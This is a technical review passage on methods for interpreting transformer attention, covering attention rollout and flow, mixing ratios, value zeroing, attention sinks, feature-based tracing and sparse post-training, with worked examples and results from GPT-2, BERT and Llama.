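GPT-2's input at position $i$ is $e_i + p_i$, the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position. The model then normalises this sum, in effect dividing it by the standard deviation of its entries, $\sigma_i$. Apart from terms that cannot affect the softmax, the score that a head gives position $j$ when it computes the output for position $i$ is the sum of six terms:

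$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^\top + b\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

$W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and $b$ is a learned vector. The term $e_i W e_j^\top$ compares the two tokens, and $p_i W p_j^\top$ compares their positions. The last two terms depend only on the token or the position that receives the weight.

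The token comparison shows that some heads join pieces of words and names. For the piece "iens", heads 4 and 7 give their highest token score to "sap", as in "sapiens". For "Jackson", head 7 ranks "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" highest. Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's token scores distinguish tokens that form a word or phrase with the current token from those that don't. Head 7 scored 0.88 and head 5 scored 0.29, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

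A first-layer weight is therefore a weight on one token, but it may not depend on which word that token is. The position terms increase the weight on nearby tokens whatever the words are, and the normalisation increases the weight on the first token of the text.

In GPT-2, the vectors that these weights multiply still include position. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes Pythia-70M, an open model in which position enters only as a rotation of the queries and keys, so the first layer's weights multiply vectors that depend on the token alone. The GloVe rerun was meant to create this condition, which Pythia-70M meets without any alteration to the trained model. But the condition holds only for the first layer, which in GPT-2 has 12 of the 144 heads.

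### Tracing the weights back to the input

For the later layers, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed following the weights back to the input tokens. Their *attention rollout* treats each weight as the proportion of one vector that comes from another. It averages the heads of layer $l$ into one matrix $W^{(l)}$, and allows for the residual connection by mixing this matrix equally with the identity matrix $I$, which links each position only to itself:

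$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(1)} = A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

Row $i$ of $\tilde{A}^{(l)}$ estimates the share of each input token in the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. The earlier three-token example used the same multiplication to convert pooling weights into shares of the pooled vector.

Suppose a text has two tokens. In the first layer, position 1 puts a weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on position 2, while position 2 puts 0.6 on position 1 and 0.4 on itself. With the residual connection included, the shares of tokens 1 and 2 are 0.6 and 0.4 at position 1, and 0.3 and 0.7 at position 2. In the second layer, position 1 puts 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on position 2, and the residual connection changes these weights to 0.9 and 0.1. Token 1's share at position 1 is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57, and token 2's is 0.43, whereas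 a heat map of the second layer's attention weights would show 0.8 and 0.2.

*Attention flow* treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between a position and each token. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe. In the example, token 1 gets 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and token 2 gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the results need not add up to 1.

To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the answer depends on "key". In 2,000 test sentences, they replaced one token at a time with a blank and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They computed the rank correlation between these changes and the attention at the marker token from which the model makes its prediction.

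| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the upper layers, rollout and flow identify the important words much better than the raw weights do. But the first layer's raw weights do about as well (0.69) as rollout does after all six layers (0.71), as one would expect if mixing makes the later weights less reliable.

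Rollout's first-layer correlation is oddly low. In that layer, the residual correction raises the marker's weight on itself and halves its weights on all the other tokens, which leaves the order of those tokens unchanged. If the correlation covers the marker too, moving this one token up the ranking was enough to lower the correlation from 0.69 to 0.32. Small differences between such correlations are therefore not very reliable.

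Rollout also ignores the lengths and directions of the vectors and the small network that processes each position after attention, and it assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute equally. Abnar and Zuidema warn about these simplifications, and add that both rollout and flow will favour the tokens at the start in models that read only to the left. On a version of DistilBERT trained to classify film reviews, the advantage of rollout and flow over raw weights almost vanished. In the last layer, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

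### Measuring the vectors as well as the weights

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measures the contributions instead of assuming they are equal. The measurement starts from the vector that position $j$ sends to position $i$. In head $h$ this is $\alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)$, where $f^h$ applies the head's value matrix and its part of the output matrix, so a large attention weight adds little when $f^h(x_j)$ is short.

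Next they add the residual connection, $x_i$, at its true length. The last step is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the standard deviation is a single number for the whole vector, so the normalisation can apply to each part separately. With $g$ for this operation, the output splits exactly into a part from the context, a part from the position itself and a constant:

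$$\tilde{x}_i = \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} g\Big(\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)\Big)}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{g\Big(\sum_h \alpha^h_{ii} f^h(x_i)\Big) + g(x_i)}_{\text{position itself}} + \beta$$

The *mixing ratio* is the length of the context part divided by the sum of the lengths of the two parts. Kobayashi and colleagues computed it for the smaller BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, adding one component at a time.

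| What the calculation includes | Average mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights and an equal residual connection, as in rollout | 48.6% |
| Attention weights, value vectors and the actual residual connection | 22.3% |
| All of these and layer normalisation | 18.8% |

Less than a fifth of a position's new vector comes from other positions, because the residual connection carries a much longer vector than attention adds. Judging by the attention weights alone, nearly all of it would seem to come from other positions. The actual share was even lower in the larger BERT, at 15%, and higher in a very small one, at 37%.

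These figures describe one layer at a time, so they are not enough to support the token reading. If a position kept 81.2% of its vector in each of 12 layers, and none of what it lost came back, only about 8% of the original would remain. This estimate is rough, because vector lengths do not combine like proportions and the calculation leaves out the small network after attention. Still, it is close to the median contribution of 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues found in the same model with Hidden Token Attribution. Under rollout's assumption, the same calculation would leave 0.03%. Most of each vector in the last layer can therefore come from other tokens even if every layer mixes slowly.

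### Switching off one value vector

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) makes a related objection to the mixing ratio. In a later layer, the residual connection preserves a representation that is already contextual, so a low ratio does not mean that the vector still represents its token. The paper proposes *value zeroing*, which measures how much one position depends on another by removing the second position's contribution.

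The method works on one layer at a time. It sets the value vector of position $j$ to zero in every head, leaves all the queries and keys as they were, and recomputes the layer's output at position $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the old one:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do too. Deleting the token from the input would also change the weights, and the two effects would be hard to separate. The comparison uses the output of the whole layer, so it includes the small network that the mixing ratio leaves out.

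The test used sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do". BERT filled in the masked verb correctly 96% of the time, so a good measure should show that the masked position draws on "pictures". Raw attention weights identified such cue words less well than random scores did, and value zeroing identified them better than any other measure the paper compared.

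Two more tests depend less on expectations about which words BERT should use. In the first, a classifier predicted from the masked position whether the answer was singular or plural. If a measure correctly identifies the layers where that position draws on the cue word, the classifier should do better in those layers. The second tested how well the scores from all layers predicted the effect of blanking out each input word. The table gives the rank correlations for pretrained BERT.

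| Measure | Agreement with the classifier, by layer | Agreement with the effect of blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Adding the residual connection and normalisation | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

Value zeroing did best in both tests, but 0.26 is a weak correlation. The paper used rollout to combine the layers for all four measures, so the right-hand column also depends on rollout's assumption that contributions multiply from layer to layer. The −0.10 for attention weights is therefore a result for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema had reported 0.71 for rollout on a similar grammatical agreement task, using a small model trained only on that task, but this success did not carry over to BERT.

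Within a single layer, value zeroing also measures dependence on a position rather than on a word. If the position of "ate" stores information from "Chris", the method would attribute that information to "ate". It may also understate a position's role when several positions carry the same information, because removing one then changes little.

### Attention sinks in current models

Language models that read from left to right often put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call a position that draws much attention but contributes little an *attention sink*. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, studied sinks with a measure that takes account of the direction of the vectors as well as their length. If $\tilde{v}_j$ is the vector that position $j$ offers and $o_i$ is the output at position $i$, the *contribution weight* is

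$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, \alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j \rangle}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

The contribution weights for one output add up to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative. Suppose each vector is a single number. The first token has a value of −0.1 and an attention weight of 0.7, and the other tokens all have a value of 1 and share the remaining 0.3. The output is −0.07 + 0.3 = 0.23. The first token's contribution weight is −0.07 / 0.23, or about −0.3, and the others' add up to about 1.3. A heat map of the attention weights would show the first token as by far the most important.

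To check the measure, Cunningham and Cirone ranked the tokens in each layer of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They removed the highest or lowest fraction by setting those tokens' value vectors to zero, then recorded how much worse the model became at predicting the text. Ranking by contribution weight instead of attention weight made removing the top tokens more damaging and removing the bottom tokens less damaging. Raw attention was the worst of the four rankings. The main experiment left the sinks in place, because removing them breaks the model and would have made attention look even worse.

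In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14.2% of the contribution. The paper lists identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter version, so one row may be a copying error. For the 1-billion-parameter version, the figures were 63.2% and 24.3%.

Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks do more than take up attention that a head does not need, which is the role earlier accounts gave them. The first token's value vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the others point slightly towards one another. Many small weights on other tokens would therefore add up to a drift in one direction, which the first token partly cancels. When the researchers shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions became steadily worse, so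 the token's contribution has an effect even though it is small.

Sinks also limit what any correction for mixing can achieve. In a model where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the first position never receives information from another token, so its vector depends only on the first token in every layer. That position fully meets the condition behind the token reading, but its attention weight still greatly overstates what the token contributes. Even among the other tokens, attention weights explained only 45% of the variance in contribution weights, compared with 83% for attention weights multiplied by the cosine.

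Like value zeroing, contribution weights measure what a position adds to an attention layer. The removal experiments also act on value vectors inside the network, not on input words. Good results in these experiments show that the measure identifies important positions, but not how much of each position's vector comes from its own token.

### Whether a position still stands for its token

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues tested this last assumption in *LLMs Explain't* (2026). They had planned to study how language models relate a specific term such as "Labradoodle" to a general one such as "dog", using attention. Before interpreting an attention weight between the two positions, they checked whether the hidden states still corresponded to the words.

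Abdelhalim and colleagues report that hidden states quickly became mixtures of several positions, and that by the middle layers the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and its original embedding had dropped substantially. They also shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions. The resulting attention maps still looked as if they showed linguistic relations. They conclude that such maps cannot support explanations in terms of words.

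The shuffling result is the more useful of the two for judging a static-embedding control. If a map can still look linguistic after someone scrambles the words, finding that it survives a change of embeddings may also be little evidence that it reflects the words. But the paper gives no figures for its attention experiments, so readers can't tell how similar the maps were before and after. A map that looks plausible is also a weaker result than a specific pattern, such as more weight on "of" after "some".

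A model can rotate the information about a token into new directions without losing it, so the drop in cosine does not show that the information is gone. Brunner and colleagues' linear map still worked in BERT's upper layers, where direct comparison failed. For left-to-right models, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the token is almost always recoverable in principle. In practice, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reports almost perfect recovery of content words from GPT-2's last layer. Most of the failures were frequent function words, a class that includes "some" and "of".

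The same vectors also hold a lot of information about other tokens. *Rep2Text* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs a 16-token passage from the single vector at its last position in Llama-3.1-8B. Given a passage that began "List of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards", it produced one that began "List of films submitted to the 80th Academy Awards". The structure of the text was easiest to recover from around layer 10, and the names in it from around layer 15. So a vector in a current model can hold both its own token and the gist of the text before it, which makes it useful to ask which part of the vector a given head responds to.

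### Attention as a link between features

Researchers can answer that question by splitting hidden states into *features*, directions that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun". They find the features by training a separate network to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a small number of directions from a large dictionary. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used these sums to explain attention scores in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. If $u_a$ are the features at the position that attends and $v_b$ those at the position it attends to, then, apart from bias and error terms,

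$$s = \Big(\sum_a u_a\Big)^{\!\top} W \Big(\sum_b v_b\Big) = \sum_{a,b} u_a^\top W v_b$$

This is the expansion that Kamoda and colleagues applied to GPT-2's first layer, but with features in place of token and position vectors. Because it uses features, it works in any layer, however much the vectors have mixed.

In one example, the model reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". Several heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because of a feature at "Sally" that means roughly "name of an aunt or uncle". The model can build that feature only by bringing information over from the first "Aunt". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature in the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The attention weight on the position of "Sally" therefore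 also depends on "Aunt", so a static vector for "Sally" could not produce it.

Sometimes the relevant feature comes from the word itself. Solinsky and Pakhomov followed grammatical number through Pythia-70M and found features for plural nouns that attention copies to the position where the model predicts the verb. Removing these features at a plural subject, such as "men" in "the men in the park", made the model produce singular verbs. The method gave similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. Interpreting attention weights as reflecting the input tokens is close to correct here, because "men" is plural in any sentence.

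These analyses are hard to carry out because dozens of heads may take part in one link between two features. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduced the number by training existing models further. They add a gate to every attention weight. The gate is either open or shut, and the probability that it is open depends on the query and the key:

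$$G_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big), \qquad o_i = \sum_j G_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's text predictions nearly as good as before. When a gate is shut, nothing passes directly between the two positions in that head. After training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer in a letter-copying task required 61 heads in the original model but only 9 in the sparse one.

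They then examined how GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". In the sparse model, five heads accounted for 80% of the link between the features for "large" and the prediction of "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original model. All five attend from the end of the prompt to the position of "large", where their keys respond to features related to both "large" and "opposite", which comes earlier in the prompt. A heat map would show a weight on "large", but the heads are responding to something closer to "large, whose opposite is needed".

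Meister and colleagues studied sparse attention in text classifiers. Sparsity left fewer weights to examine but did not restore the link between the weights and the input words. Draye and colleagues do not try to restore that link. Having fewer connections makes it practical to investigate which features each one carries, and those features may involve several words.

### How these methods compare with the control

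The methods differ in what they require and in which model their results describe.

| Method | Model it describes | Extra work | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe rerun | A new one | Training a small network | The two models have the same pattern for the same reason |
| First-layer weights | The original | Almost none | The first layer is the one that matters |
| Rollout | The original | Multiplying matrices | Weights act as proportions, and half of each vector stays in place |
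| Mixing ratio | The original | Computing the vectors that positions exchange | The length of a vector measures its importance |
| Value zeroing | The original | About one extra run of the model per token | Removing one position at a time reveals its role |
| Contribution weights | The original | Computing the vectors that positions exchange | Agreement with the output's direction measures importance |
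| Feature analysis | The original | Training feature dictionaries | The features capture what the heads respond to |
| Sparse post-training | A retrained version | Further training of the whole model | The retrained model works much like the original |

Rerunning the experiment with GloVe took little computation because the training set and the network above the word vectors were both small. For a large language model, rollout is more practical because it needs only the attention weights from one run, whereas nobody can replace the contextual representations inside Llama with static ones and still have a comparable model. Attention flow takes more computation than rollout, and Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the amount grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. The feature methods take the most. Draye and colleagues limited their feature analysis to GPT-2 because training the dictionaries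 for OLMo-7B would have taken too much computation.

Sparse post-training shares a weakness with the GloVe rerun, since its simplified heads belong to a changed model. The change is smaller, though, because training starts from the original parameters and an extra loss term keeps the new model's predictions close to the old one's. The dense GPT-2 used over eight times as many heads as the sparse model for the same link between "large" and "small", so the sparse circuit is at best a simplified account of how the original works.

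Most of these methods would not transfer directly to the study of "some", because its attention weights came from a pooling layer above a BiLSTM, and rollout and value zeroing both rely on the structure of a transformer. Hidden Token Attribution uses gradients, so it could run from the states under the pooling layer back through the BiLSTM and all 24 layers of BERT-large to the vectors that enter the first layer. Multiplying each position's pooling weight by the resulting shares would estimate how much of the pooled vector comes from "some". The estimate would have the usual faults of a gradient measure, but the weights and the shares would both come from the model that made the predictions.
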